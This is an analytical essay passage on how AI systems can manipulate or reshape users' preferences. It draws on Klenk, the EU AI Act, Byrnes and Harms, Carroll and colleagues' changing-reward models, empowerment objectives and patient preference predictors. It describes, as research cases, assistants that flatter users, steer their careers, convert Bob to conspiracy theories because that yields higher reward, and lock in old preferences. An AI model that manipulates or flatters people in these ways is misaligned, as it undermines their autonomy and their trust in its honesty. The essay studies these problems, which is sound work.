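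Defining manipulation as bypassing reason covers too much if bypassing reason means using anything other than rational argument. A smoker may learn nothing new from a picture of a diseased lung, but few people would call showing it to him manipulation. Dressing up for a job interview isn't usually manipulative either, even though a good suit is weak evidence of what a person is like at work.

The encyclopedia also describes the view that manipulators trick people into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unreasonable suspicion or too much guilt. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account. The account explains what was wrong with the flattering assistant if the student now has an inflated idea of their talent. It is harder to apply to a new final end, because followers of Hume deny that such an end can be faulty. It also leaves out nagging and peer pressure,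 which need not involve a trick.

Klenk's own definition is that manipulation is *careless* influence. One party, M, manipulates another, S, if and only if two things are true:

- M aims to get S to do, think or feel something by some method.
- M disregards whether the method reveals to S whatever reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A salesman may sincerely believe that a car suits a buyer. He is still manipulative if he appeals to the buyer's pride and would have done so even if the appeal gave the buyer no insight into why the car was a good choice.

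By this definition, most parents of small children are manipulators. A father who gets his two-year-old into her coat by pretending it is a bear is not trying to show her why she should keep warm. Klenk accepts this, because he uses "manipulation" as a neutral word and suspects that manipulating young children is often permissible. Most people use the word as a criticism, and they will regard the father as a counterexample to the definition.

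The definition also seems to miss some cases. Suppose the recruiting assistant took care to show the student good reasons for teaching but deliberately never mentioned a good reason for staying in law. Klenk's definition would not count this as manipulation, because the assistant did not disregard whether its method revealed reasons to teach, but most people probably would.

The flattering assistant is different because it aimed for the student's attention. On Klenk's account, it manipulated the student into talking, and the change of career was a side effect. (Klenk leaves open whether software can itself be a manipulator or is only a tool that people use to manipulate.) This description of the case seems fair, and it suggests that a system can change what someone wants without manipulating them into wanting it. If so, a developer could remove all manipulation aimed at people's ends and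 still leave influence that people might object to.

Developers might reply that an assistant cannot help influencing people, since it has to mention something first and leave something out. The encyclopedia discusses a similar defence of "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. But the fact that some influence is unavoidable does not make every influence acceptable. A man on a packed subway train cannot avoid bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

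### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act uses parts of several of these definitions. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The prohibition applies only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

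The honest assistant clearly complies with the article. The recruiting assistant might violate it if it misled the student, but a student who became a contented teacher would find it hard to show significant harm. The flattering assistant is a borderline case because the article covers effects as well as aims, but a regulator would still have to show that the praise was a purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Since the article is about decisions and harm, a system could probably change a person's final ends without violating it, as long as the person came to no harm.

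### Byrnes's doubt about the distinction

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that the everyday distinction between counsel and manipulation depends on a false picture of the self. Byrnes works on the safety of future AI systems with brain-like motivations. He wants a definition of manipulation precise enough to build into such a system, so that it could talk to people without gradually reshaping what they want.

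Byrnes starts with how people explain behaviour. Someone watching a woman reach for her coffee can predict that she will end up drinking it, though not exactly how her hand will move, and explains this by saying she wants the coffee. Byrnes thinks that people intuitively picture such a want as having no cause and starting in the self, so causal explanations can feel threatening. A man who learns that a hormone released by his empty stomach makes him want food may feel a little like a puppet.

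Byrnes thinks people use the same picture to decide whether someone has been manipulated. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, the chain of causes seems to lead back to Bob's will and stop there. But every want has earlier causes, so no chain stops at anyone's will. Byrnes concludes that the everyday idea of manipulation does not match anything in the world. He adds that people are more likely to call a conversation "counsel" if they think it was good and "manipulation" if they think it was bad.

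This resembles Strawson's regress, but Byrnes uses it to cast doubt on a distinction that AI developers rely on. He expects the problem to get worse as AI systems improve, because a system that can predict how people will respond to anything it says will rely less and less on the idea that they have a will of their own. He says people who become skilled at influencing others usually keep doing it, and think of it as inspiration or leadership.

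### Definitions that do without an uncaused self

Byrnes then considers whether researchers could define manipulation without the false picture. In 2024, Max Harms proposed, as a stopgap, comparing what a person wants with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. He admitted that he could not formally separate good influence from bad, so his AI would avoid both and would be reluctant even to discuss the history of philosophy. Byrnes thinks the problem is worse than Harms admits, because even plain facts can change what people want, and the honest assistant would therefore have had to withhold how few lawyers become judges.

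Harms replied in the comments that he meant to protect people's final ends, not their plans. His AI could tell him that a shop was closed, even though he would then stop wanting to go there. But it should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him harrowing stories about their suffering. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but said he had no idea how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

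Harms's distinction fits many ordinary facts, but it has a drawback. Someone who has never thought about pigs might be grateful for the stories and regard them as an education. The distinction is also hard to draw for vague ends, such as being a good parent, because it is often unclear whether the end has changed or the person has only found a better way to pursue it.

Another approach is to design an AI that is indifferent to what people end up wanting. It would give them relevant information without selecting it to push them toward particular wants. Byrnes says this approach fits everyday intuitions well and has many merits. But he wants AI systems to discover important and surprising things and explain them to people, and he doubts that a system could do this without aiming for them to understand. A good teacher notices where a student is confused and tries another explanation. The teacher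 is trying to change what the student believes, which often changes what the student wants.

One commenter suggested that an AI could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, but not for them to accept any particular conclusion. Another would let it influence people's beliefs on questions they had asked about, without planning for what they would then do. This seems to answer the objection in the law student's case, since an assistant could try hard to make sure the student understood what teaching is like and have no stake in whether they became a teacher. The suggestion is less helpful when it is hard to understand an argument without accepting its conclusion, as with a proof. A third commenter pointed out that a conspiracy theorist also sincerely wants people to understand, so an AI with this aim could still be wrong.

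Byrnes also considers limiting an AI's overall impact. Changing someone's goals tends to have large effects later, so a system that avoided large effects would leave people's goals alone. But good advice can have large effects too. A limit on impact would rule out an accurate remark about the odds of becoming a judge if it altered the student's next forty years, but allow a manipulative remark that only kept them online for another ten minutes.

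### Asking people what they would accept

If no definition of manipulation works, an AI could rely on people's own judgement of which kinds of influence are acceptable. Some commenters think this would be good enough. A user could tell the system not to do anything they would consider manipulative, and to bring doubtful cases to them to decide. People already consent to therapists and coaches who try to change them.

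Byrnes worries that a system with some goal of its own might also slowly shift what a whole society counts as manipulation, without breaking that society's standards at any point. He therefore says people should judge an influence before it happens, since someone who has been brainwashed may be delighted with the result, as Beth was. Consent in advance is not perfect either. One commenter noted that plenty of people agree to coaching or therapy and later feel that it manipulated them.

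Another commenter adapted a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen about how people regard their future opinions. People usually trust what they will think later, because they expect to know more by then. But they do not trust what they will think when drunk, and most refuse heroin even though they know trying it would make them want more. The commenter calls a change in someone's opinions *legitimate* if it comes from a process that person would have trusted in advance. Before the six months began, the law student could reasonably have trusted the opinions they would form with the honest assistant, but if they had known how the recruiting assistant worked, they could not reasonably have trusted the opinions they would form with it.

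This resembles Christman's test, except that the person judges the process in advance, so the new Beth's gratitude does not count. The weakness of judging in advance is that people may distrust changes that would be good for them. A man from a strict sect might think any conversation with outsiders would corrupt his judgement. Byrnes agreed that "legitimate" was a more helpful word than "not manipulative", but said it still did not give him the precise definition he wanted.

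### The compatibilist reply

Compatibilists can accept everything Byrnes says about causes. Even if every want has earlier causes, counsel and manipulation can still differ in how they change what a person wants. The honest assistant's remark about judges affected the student because it was true and bore on what they cared about. If it had been false, the student could have checked it and ignored it, and a student who cared more about prestige might have drawn a different conclusion from it. The flattering assistant's compliments would have worked equally well on someone who could not teach at all.

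Several commenters made similar points. One described deception without mentioning free will, as a case where one person tells another something false, and the other believes it and acts on it, with a result that suits the first person's preferences. Another treated the will as an attraction to whatever a person's reasoning leads them to see as good. On that view, counsel helps people see more clearly what is good, and manipulation misleads them about it. Telling the two apart this way requires some agreement about what is good, which is often in dispute when someone is choosing an end.

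Predictability is also less of a threat than Byrnes suggests. A woman may be certain that her husband will refuse a bribe, but her certainty doesn't reduce his control, because he refuses for his own reasons. Prediction becomes a means of control when someone uses it to choose which true things to say to get the result they want.

Byrnes accepts part of this reply. He says in the comments that a confused everyday idea can overlap with a precise one, and that it is pointless to argue over whether they are "really" the same. He still objects that nobody has found a precise idea that would reliably restrain a powerful AI, and the compatibilist reply does not answer that objection. It is often unclear whether an influence works through someone's judgement, as with a frightening but accurate photograph, and a system trained to get a particular result would tend to exploit such cases. Byrnes therefore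 makes a good case that the distinction between counsel and manipulation is hard to specify, though his argument that it doesn't exist is much weaker.

One commenter proposed distinguishing counsel from manipulation by whether the outcome depends on who the person is, a test that does not depend on free will. An AI set on making people want pink ponies would adapt its arguments to each listener until everyone wanted ponies, including people who hate horses. If the AI gave counsel instead, people with different values would reach different conclusions. The commenter admitted that the test needs refining, partly because good advice sometimes leads everyone to the same answer.

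A developer would have to apply this test to many conversations, because in a single conversation any of the three assistants could say the same true sentence about teachers' pay. If a thousand law students with very different interests talked to an assistant and nearly all of them decided to teach, the developer would have good reason to suspect that it was steering them. The flattering assistant might still pass, because it would praise teaching to one student and practicing law to another, depending on what kept each of them talking. To catch it, the developer would also have to check whether it gave the same compliments to students with no talent for teaching.

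## Which of a person's changing preferences an assistant should serve

In January a student wants to be a judge, and by July the same student wants to be a teacher. Even an honest assistant whose job is to help the student get what they want has to choose which preference to serve. Developers usually avoid this question by treating preferences as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what can go wrong when preferences change.

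In their opening example, a woman called Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. The assistant could hold her to the first instruction or follow the second. But if its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might instead soothe her worries about her health, because she is easier to satisfy when she has stopped worrying than when she needs constant encouragement to eat well. She would end up truly satisfied, but in a way that would have horrified her at the start.

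### A model in which preferences can change

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a *Markov decision process*, which covers any situation where a system acts repeatedly and each action affects what happens next. It has four parts:

- S is the set of states the world can be in, and s is one of them.
- A is the set of actions the system can take, and a is one of them.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.
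- R(s, a, s′) is the reward function, which gives that step a score.

A *policy*, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total score over H steps, where H is the *horizon*. The same reward function is used at every step. This suits chess, where the goal stays the same throughout the game, but not Alice, whose preferences change.

Carroll and colleagues therefore add Θ, the set of "cognitive states" a person could be in. Each state θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as the world. The same step can also get different scores, depending on which θ's reward function is used.

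A policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy gets a higher expected total when every step is scored with R_θ. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. In that case, developers have to choose whether to use Alice's scores from January or from July, because neither the mathematics nor an instruction to do what the person wants determines which to use.

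A person's cognitive state, θ, includes anything about them that affects their scores, such as beliefs and moods, so θ can change without their ends changing. Carroll and colleagues would prefer to treat changes of belief separately, but they doubt that current methods of learning preferences can reliably distinguish them from changes of ends.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example is Bob, who uses a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him some turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the system then does nothing, he goes back to normal. By his original preferences, each exposure scores −100 and each step of doing nothing scores +10, even while he is a conspiracy theorist. By his preferences as a conspiracy theorist, each exposure scores +100 and each step of doing nothing scores −100.

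Suppose the system acts five times. The first exposure happens while Bob still has his original preferences, and the other four happen after he has changed.

| Preferences used for scoring | Five exposures | Doing nothing five times |
|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has at each moment | +300 | +50 |
| Bob's original ones throughout | −500 | +50 |
| The conspiracy theorist's throughout | +500 | −500 |

No policy is best by both Bob's original preferences and his new ones, so the case is normatively ambiguous. A system that serves the preferences Bob has at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Over two steps, exposure has a total score of 0 and doing nothing scores 20. Over three, exposure scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30. The system doesn't need a goal about what Bob believes to do this, because converting him is the policy with the highest total.

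The claim that Bob is better off by 250 points assumes that the numbers are right and that scores from the two Bobs are on the same scale and can be added up. Someone defending it might say that if the original Bob had hated the idea enough, he would have scored the first exposure at −1,000 and prevented it. But then the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in response, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest would never end. The claim would be stronger if the numbers measured how well Bob's life was going, but in the example they are only the ratings he might give if asked, and people who are easier to please give higher ratings.

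In another of their examples, a person at first scores the system doing nothing at 5 and the system influencing them at 0. After being influenced, the same person scores these at 25 and 20. Over five steps, doing nothing totals 25, while influencing the person four times and then stopping totals 85. The system therefore gets a higher total by influencing the person to give higher scores, even though the person, both before and after being influenced, would rather it did nothing.

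Real systems may have the same incentive. Some recommender systems learn to maximise clicks and other engagement over many steps, and each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare this to serving Bob's preferences from moment to moment, though they say the comparison depends on simplifying assumptions. It shows that such a system would be rewarded for changing what users want if it found a way to do so, but it does not measure how often feeds actually do this.

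### Locking in the first preferences

One way to remove the system's incentive to make Bob easier to please is to score every step by the preferences he had at the start. If those are his ordinary preferences, the system leaves them unchanged.

But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants. It will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest anyway, it will try to revive that interest, because his old preferences still determine the scores. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also describe Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would soon have come to question them. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, since someone who is locked in will keep asking for more of the same.

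An assistant that learned in the first week that the law student wanted to be a judge could treat every later doubt as an obstacle. Still, people sometimes want an assistant to hold them to an earlier preference, as Alice did. She expected to change her mind and said what should happen if she did, whereas nobody asked Charlie.

### The would-be poet

Serving a person's initial preferences can also change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life, and each step of it would score −10 under his new preferences.

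An assistant that serves his present preferences should get him writing and keep him at it, however miserable he becomes, while one that serves the preferences he has at each moment should leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues regard pushing him as undesirable and leaving him alone as acceptable, though they say readers may disagree.

Leaving the would-be poet alone also has a downside. The ambition is his own, he holds it knowing that it may not bring happiness, and without help he may never write anything. Frankfurt would say that he cares about poetry, and nobody manipulated him into it. Judged by his original preferences, Bob loses nothing when an AI refuses to influence him, but the same refusal leaves what the would-be poet most wants undone. A rule that simply forbids AI systems to change people's preferences treats both refusals as equally harmless.

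The example allows the assistant only two actions, motivating him or doing nothing. A human friend would probably tell him what the life is like, ask whether he still wanted it, and help if he said yes. Developers could add this to the model as a third action, but whether it ranked best would still depend on whose preferences they used to score the result.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might give an AI system. The table shows the best policy for Bob, who starts with his ordinary preferences, and for the would-be poet.

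| Objective | What it asks the system to do | Bob | The would-be poet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Score each step by the preferences the person has at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | Score every step by the preferences the person ends up with | Convert him | Push him until the last step, then stop |
| Initial reward | Score every step by the preferences the person starts with | Leave him alone | Push him |
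| Natural shifts reward | Score each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system | Leave him alone | Push him |
| Constrained real-time reward | Use real-time reward, but only with policies that leave preferences to develop as they would have without the system | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | Maximise the current step's score and ignore later steps | Leave him alone | Push him |
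| Privileged reward | Score every step by one set of preferences that the developer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Act only if every set of preferences rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

*Final reward* relies on the idea that people judge best in hindsight. It gives the system even more freedom to influence people than real-time reward does, because it ignores the preferences they had beforehand. One exposure is enough to make converting Bob worthwhile, since the converted Bob scores it at +100. The odd policy for the poet presumably works because his old ambition returns when the pushing stops, and he then rates the years of poetry highly. Developers often train chatbots on the judgements of people who have already read the answers. Carroll and colleagues compare this to final reward and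 think it may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

*Natural shifts reward* avoids lock-in by letting preferences develop, but only as they would have without the system. This rules out aiming for improvements the person would not have reached alone. It can still influence people, too. The aspiring poet would have kept his ambition without an assistant, so the assistant serves it and makes him miserable.

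*Constrained real-time reward* prevents this by ruling out any policy that changes how a person's preferences develop. In most of the examples, the only policy left is to do nothing. A tutor or therapist under the same rule could hardly do the job, since students and patients often come in order to change.

*Myopic reward* is meant to prevent influence because a system that ignores the future has no incentive to change people for the sake of later reward. It does leave the ordinary Bob alone, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one. Some influence also raises the score immediately. In another example, a misleading headline scores well now but makes the reader trust the site less later, so only a system that looks ahead will avoid it. But looking ahead can also create an incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues prove this for simple cases in which one action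 changes a person's preferences permanently. If the average score per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, real-time reward favours making the change once the horizon is long enough. So developers cannot remove every incentive to influence people by adjusting the horizon.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. A video site might choose each video to maximise the length of the whole visit, without planning any further recommendations. But if it keeps retraining on the results, it can gradually arrive at much the same policy as a system that plans ahead.

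*Privileged reward* works if the developer picks the right preferences, such as those the person would have if calm and well informed. Carroll and colleagues find nothing wrong with the objective itself, but it leaves the developer with the original problem of deciding which preferences are right. Even a good choice may not be enough, because serving a set of preferences can lead a person to lose them, as the poet would.

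The last objective, *ParetoUD*, is the most cautious. It rules out any policy that is worse than doing nothing according to at least one reachable set of preferences. From the rest, it picks one that cannot be improved according to one set of preferences without becoming worse according to another. This can allow some influence. Taylor, for instance, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would rank staying stuck last whether still stuck, a cook or a teacher, so the system may encourage either career. But for Bob and the poet, the system can only do nothing, and Carroll and colleagues expect such cases to be common.

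ParetoUD may also be less cautious than it looks. It doesn't specify which career the system should encourage, and Carroll and colleagues let such ties be broken arbitrarily. A company that earned a fee for each new teacher could steer everyone in Taylor's position into teaching and still meet the standard. The recruiting assistant from the law student's case could do the same to any student as undecided as Taylor.

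None of the eight objectives handles every example well, and the two that never push anyone in the table avoid it because the assistant does nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what is best for a person whose preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends in acceptable ways without a theory of which of a friend's changing selves to serve.

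### The same numbers with a different story

In one argument for why no formula of this kind is likely to succeed, they describe a tired woman scrolling through bad news on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges and scores each one at −100. Once she has some energy, she wants nudges, even those she would get while tired, and scores each one at +100.

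Her numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people who think the system should leave Bob alone would say the trainer should nudge her. Any objective based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it will get one of them wrong. Someone could avoid this conclusion by insisting that the trainer should respect what the tired woman wants, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging her may be paternalistic.

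If the cases differ, they probably differ in how the change comes about. The trainer gets the woman exercising, and she finds out for herself that she feels better. Bob comes to believe false things. Hume might say that Bob's final ends haven't changed, since he still wants to know what is going on in the world and is now wrong about it. Christman would ask whether each would have resisted the influence if they had understood it. The model can't represent the answer, because its reward functions score what the system does and not the change from one set of preferences to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that future versions could let people say directly how they want to be influenced.

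### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran (2026) take up that suggestion in *Constructive Alignment*. They think AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so developers should aim to govern this influence rather than avoid it. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, which is little use for a system people talk to every day.

They begin with three claims about preferences. Preferences come in layers, from passing urges through practical goals and commitments to abstract values. They change over time. And people construct them partly through interaction, including when somebody asks what they prefer, as Slovic argued about bets. In their model, the system tries to improve a person's well-being over a whole period, but only with policies that meet certain conditions. They describe five:

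- *Inner coherence*: the system should not create too much conflict between layers, for example by helping a man earn more for his family in a way that keeps him from ever seeing them.
- *Reflective endorsement*: at the end of the period, the person should not strongly regret how things went.
- *Bounded influence*: the person's preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor.
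- *Epistemic integrity*: the system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that the person's preferences depend on.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The conditions handle the earlier examples better together than separately. Reflective endorsement alone would allow the system to convert Bob, because he has no regrets afterwards. Final reward has the same flaw. Epistemic integrity rules out the conversion, which depends on false beliefs, but allows the trainer's nudge, so it separates two cases that the scores could not. Reflective endorsement counts against pushing the would-be poet into a life he would regret.

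Beth, the philosopher whose dean had her brainwashed, is a harder case. She endorses her new life, her values no longer conflict, and the brainwashers need not have told her anything false. Of the first four conditions, only bounded influence clearly protects her. But, as with limits on an AI system's overall impact, a limit low enough to stop the brainwashers might also stop the law student's honest assistant. Measuring influence against a different baseline, such as a good human adviser, could help, because the adviser might have had the same effect on the student. The result would then depend heavily on who chooses the baseline.

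Kanwal and Tran's paper is a formal sketch with no experiments, and it leaves open how to measure a change in preferences, how much change to allow and what baseline to use. Kanwal and Tran also admit that comparing people with how they would have been without the system works badly when they were already on a harmful course, as with addiction. For example, a smoker who wants to quit may need a large change soon.

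*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a whole population. It argues that assistants which personalise their answers aim to match a user's current preferences, and so don't allow for changes in the user or in society. It examines how this interacts with changing conditions, how people are connected and how much they differ. Lock-in could matter more across a population, because people whose assistants hold them to old views also influence their friends.

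### Preserving the power to pursue any end

A different approach is to protect people's ability to pursue whatever ends they come to have, without deciding which of those ends to serve. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) presented an early version in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, published the year before the work on changing rewards. They argued that an AI system can do everything people intend and still leave them with less control over their future. A system meant to fulfil people's intentions can make its task easier by making those intentions simpler. Even an honest adviser that doesn't seek power could gradually narrow the options people consider.

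Mitelut and colleagues supported this with simulations in which AI systems recommended actions to simulated people. When the systems could affect people's values, those values could change drastically even if the systems' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. This shows that small, steady pressures can add up in a simple model, but not that they do in real life, where other influences may counteract them. The researchers concluded that developers should make preserving agency a separate goal, and proposed fixed limits on how far AI systems may influence values, much like the later idea of bounded influence. They also argued that AI systems would increasingly have to judge whether people were losing agency, which would give the systems considerable authority over the people they were protecting.

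More recently, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed that AI systems should "softly" maximise a measure of human power, favouring actions that increase it without always taking the one with the highest score. They suggested that this might be safer than maximising a measure of what people want.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the measure from a list of conditions that it ought to meet. For each goal g that a person might have, the system estimates C(g), the probability that they would achieve g if they wanted it, reduced for any delay. The person's power is then

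I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where Σ means adding up over all the possible goals, and the power of 2 is the value they suggest for a setting that favours reliable options. Suppose, counting only careers, that a student could certainly become a judge, a teacher, a nurse or a cook. The sum is 4, so the student's power is 2. If each career had only an even chance of working out, the sum would be 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the student's power would be 0, the same as with a single certain career. When there are many people, the system gives more weight to those with less power.

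Because the system never has to know what the student wants, it has no first preference to lock in and, unlike a system using real-time reward, gains nothing by making the student easier to please. It could help the would-be poet without pushing him, by making sure he could become a poet if he chose to. Heitzig and Potham argue that such a system would also tend to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. Their working hypothesis is that a system that ignores people's actual goals can be both useful and safe.

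Such a system might not help with ends that require giving something up. Having a child closes off many other ways of living, and so does ten years of training as a surgeon. If a couple asked for help in having a child, the system might be slower to help than they would like, because it was also keeping their other options open. Its tendency to follow orders might outweigh this, but that probably depends on which possible goals the designers include and how the system models people's behaviour.

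The measure also allows a system to change what people want, as long as they keep control over what happens to them. It counts what people could achieve if they wanted to, whatever they want now. If the brainwashers changed only Beth's values, she could still return to her old life if she ever wanted to, so her power would be the same as before.

Kanwal and Tran try to close this gap with their fifth condition, that a system should preserve people's flexibility in what they believe and value as well as their options in the outside world. This would count against Beth's brainwashing, which left her with no competing values against which to reconsider her new life. But people also lose flexibility when they come to love someone. A father who could no longer stop caring about his daughter would count as less flexible than before she was born, yet Frankfurt would deny that he had lost any control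 worth having.

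## Letting an AI judge what a person wants

An AI system can keep people's options open without judging what they want. But someone eventually has to choose, and sometimes the person concerned can't or would rather not. An AI system could predict what they would choose, advise them, or choose for them. Predicting leaves people the most control, as long as a person still makes the decision.

### Patients who cannot speak

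The most developed proposals for predicting people's wishes come from medicine. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married woman of 26. Her heart stopped, and the lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want to go on living.

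Relatives in this position usually try to make a *substituted judgement*, which means choosing what the patient would choose if she could. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites research from 2006 showing that their accuracy rarely exceeds 68 per cent, while guessing between two options would be right half the time. Earp and colleagues say that relatives do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best.

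In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a *Patient Preference Predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea's roots to 2007. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public what treatment they would want in various imagined situations, and record facts such as their age, education and religion. A statistical model would then use the answers of people with similar characteristics to estimate what a patient would want. It might predict, for example, that most young women with a background like S's would not want tube feeding in her condition.

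S may not be like most young women, though. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the objection that treatment decisions should reflect the patient's own values, not correlations across a population. Earp and colleagues try to meet it with a *personalised* predictor, the P4. Developers would further train a language model on text by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. If S's own writing suggested she would want to continue, the P4 could report this even if most women her age would not. It would also estimate how certain she would be and how much say she would want her family to have.

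### How well the predictions work

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues said in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026) that they had yet to complete and formally test a detailed prototype. The closest thing so far is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used other machine-learning methods on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One model used only demographic facts, one used the kind of data found in health records, and one used richer information about personal preferences. Each predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. All three did better than the person's own partner, and their average accuracy reached 70.6 per cent.

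That is only slightly above the older figure for relatives, which came from different questions. Such scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how many people gave the more common answer. If 70 per cent of a group want resuscitation, a program that always predicts yes will be right 70 per cent of the time without using any information about the individuals.

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on 50 artificial patients generated from the real answers of people who had had cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy was 53 per cent with five choices and 64 per cent with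 ten, after which further examples helped less. A newer model might need fewer examples, but S never answered any such questions.

Giving a model more information about someone does not always improve its predictions much. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to 500 questions about their background, personality and thinking. They then compared the twins with the real people in 19 further studies, on subjects such as politics, privacy and shopping, and scored each twin by how close its answer was to the person's on the available scale. The twins scored 75 per cent, while random answers scored 63 per cent. Twins based on 14 demographic facts did about as well as those based on all 500 answers.

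The extra detail made the twins better at telling people apart, though the correlation between their answers and the real ones was still only about 0.2. The twins' answers varied less than people's and were less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or strong political views. Patients with unusual wishes, who have the most to gain from a personalised predictor, may be among the hardest to predict.

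Earp and colleagues mention a more encouraging study, in which models based on interviews scored about 85 per cent. Peng and colleagues explain that this score is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, so it does not mean the models were right 85 per cent of the time.

Predictors are also limited in how accurate they can be because patients change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Nobody can ask S whether a prediction about her was right, so researchers have to test predictors on people who can still answer, mostly by asking about imagined illnesses. But people who dread a feeding tube when healthy may accept one when they need it. Earp and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that it applies equally to predictions by relatives.

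### Whether a correct prediction is enough

Some critics would object to a P4 even if it were always right. If a woman is ill on election day and a neighbour who knows exactly how she would vote casts her ballot, the result is the one she wanted, but she has not voted. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue that digital twins do not respect patients' autonomy. They think that respecting a patient requires understanding the personal reasoning behind her preferences, which depends on knowing her and the story of her life. (They later helped to develop the Swiss predictor.)

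Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If a grandfather has said that he would not want treatment in a coma with little chance of full recovery, his family can respect his wish without knowing exactly why he holds it. A P4 could also point to evidence, such as an old email in which a man, sad that a friend's father could not communicate after a stroke, wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that. The family could then decide how much weight to give the email.

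This reply shows that a P4 need not be worse than a relative, but not that its prediction is the patient's own decision. S cannot make a decision, so other people must choose what happens to her feeding tube, and a prediction can give them better evidence of what she wanted. That defence does not work for someone who can still speak. If an assistant correctly predicted that the law student would decide to teach, and enrolled the student on a training course without asking, it would still have taken the decision away from the student.

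People can also decide in advance whether to allow such predictions. The philosopher Jakob Mainz argues that many people care how others work out their wishes, as well as what treatment they get. For example, a woman might hate the idea of doctors consulting her social media posts. Earp and colleagues would therefore make the P4 voluntary wherever possible and let people choose which information it uses. They also cite a finding that only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning that relatives often do not know what patients want.

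Other bioethicists have suggested using a P4 to draft an *advance directive*, a document in which people record their wishes about future treatment. A healthy person could correct the draft and sign it, which would make it her own decision. But the draft might influence her, just as biased suggestions influenced essay writers who accepted none of them. And if she has never thought about feeding tubes, she may have no firm preference to check the draft against.

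### What behaviour leaves open

A P4 only has to predict what a patient would choose. An assistant meant to give people what they *want* has a harder task, because people sometimes choose things they don't want. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that someone's behaviour alone isn't enough to separate their preferences from their mistakes. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), which Armstrong co-wrote, explains that an observer also needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as choosing well or badly.

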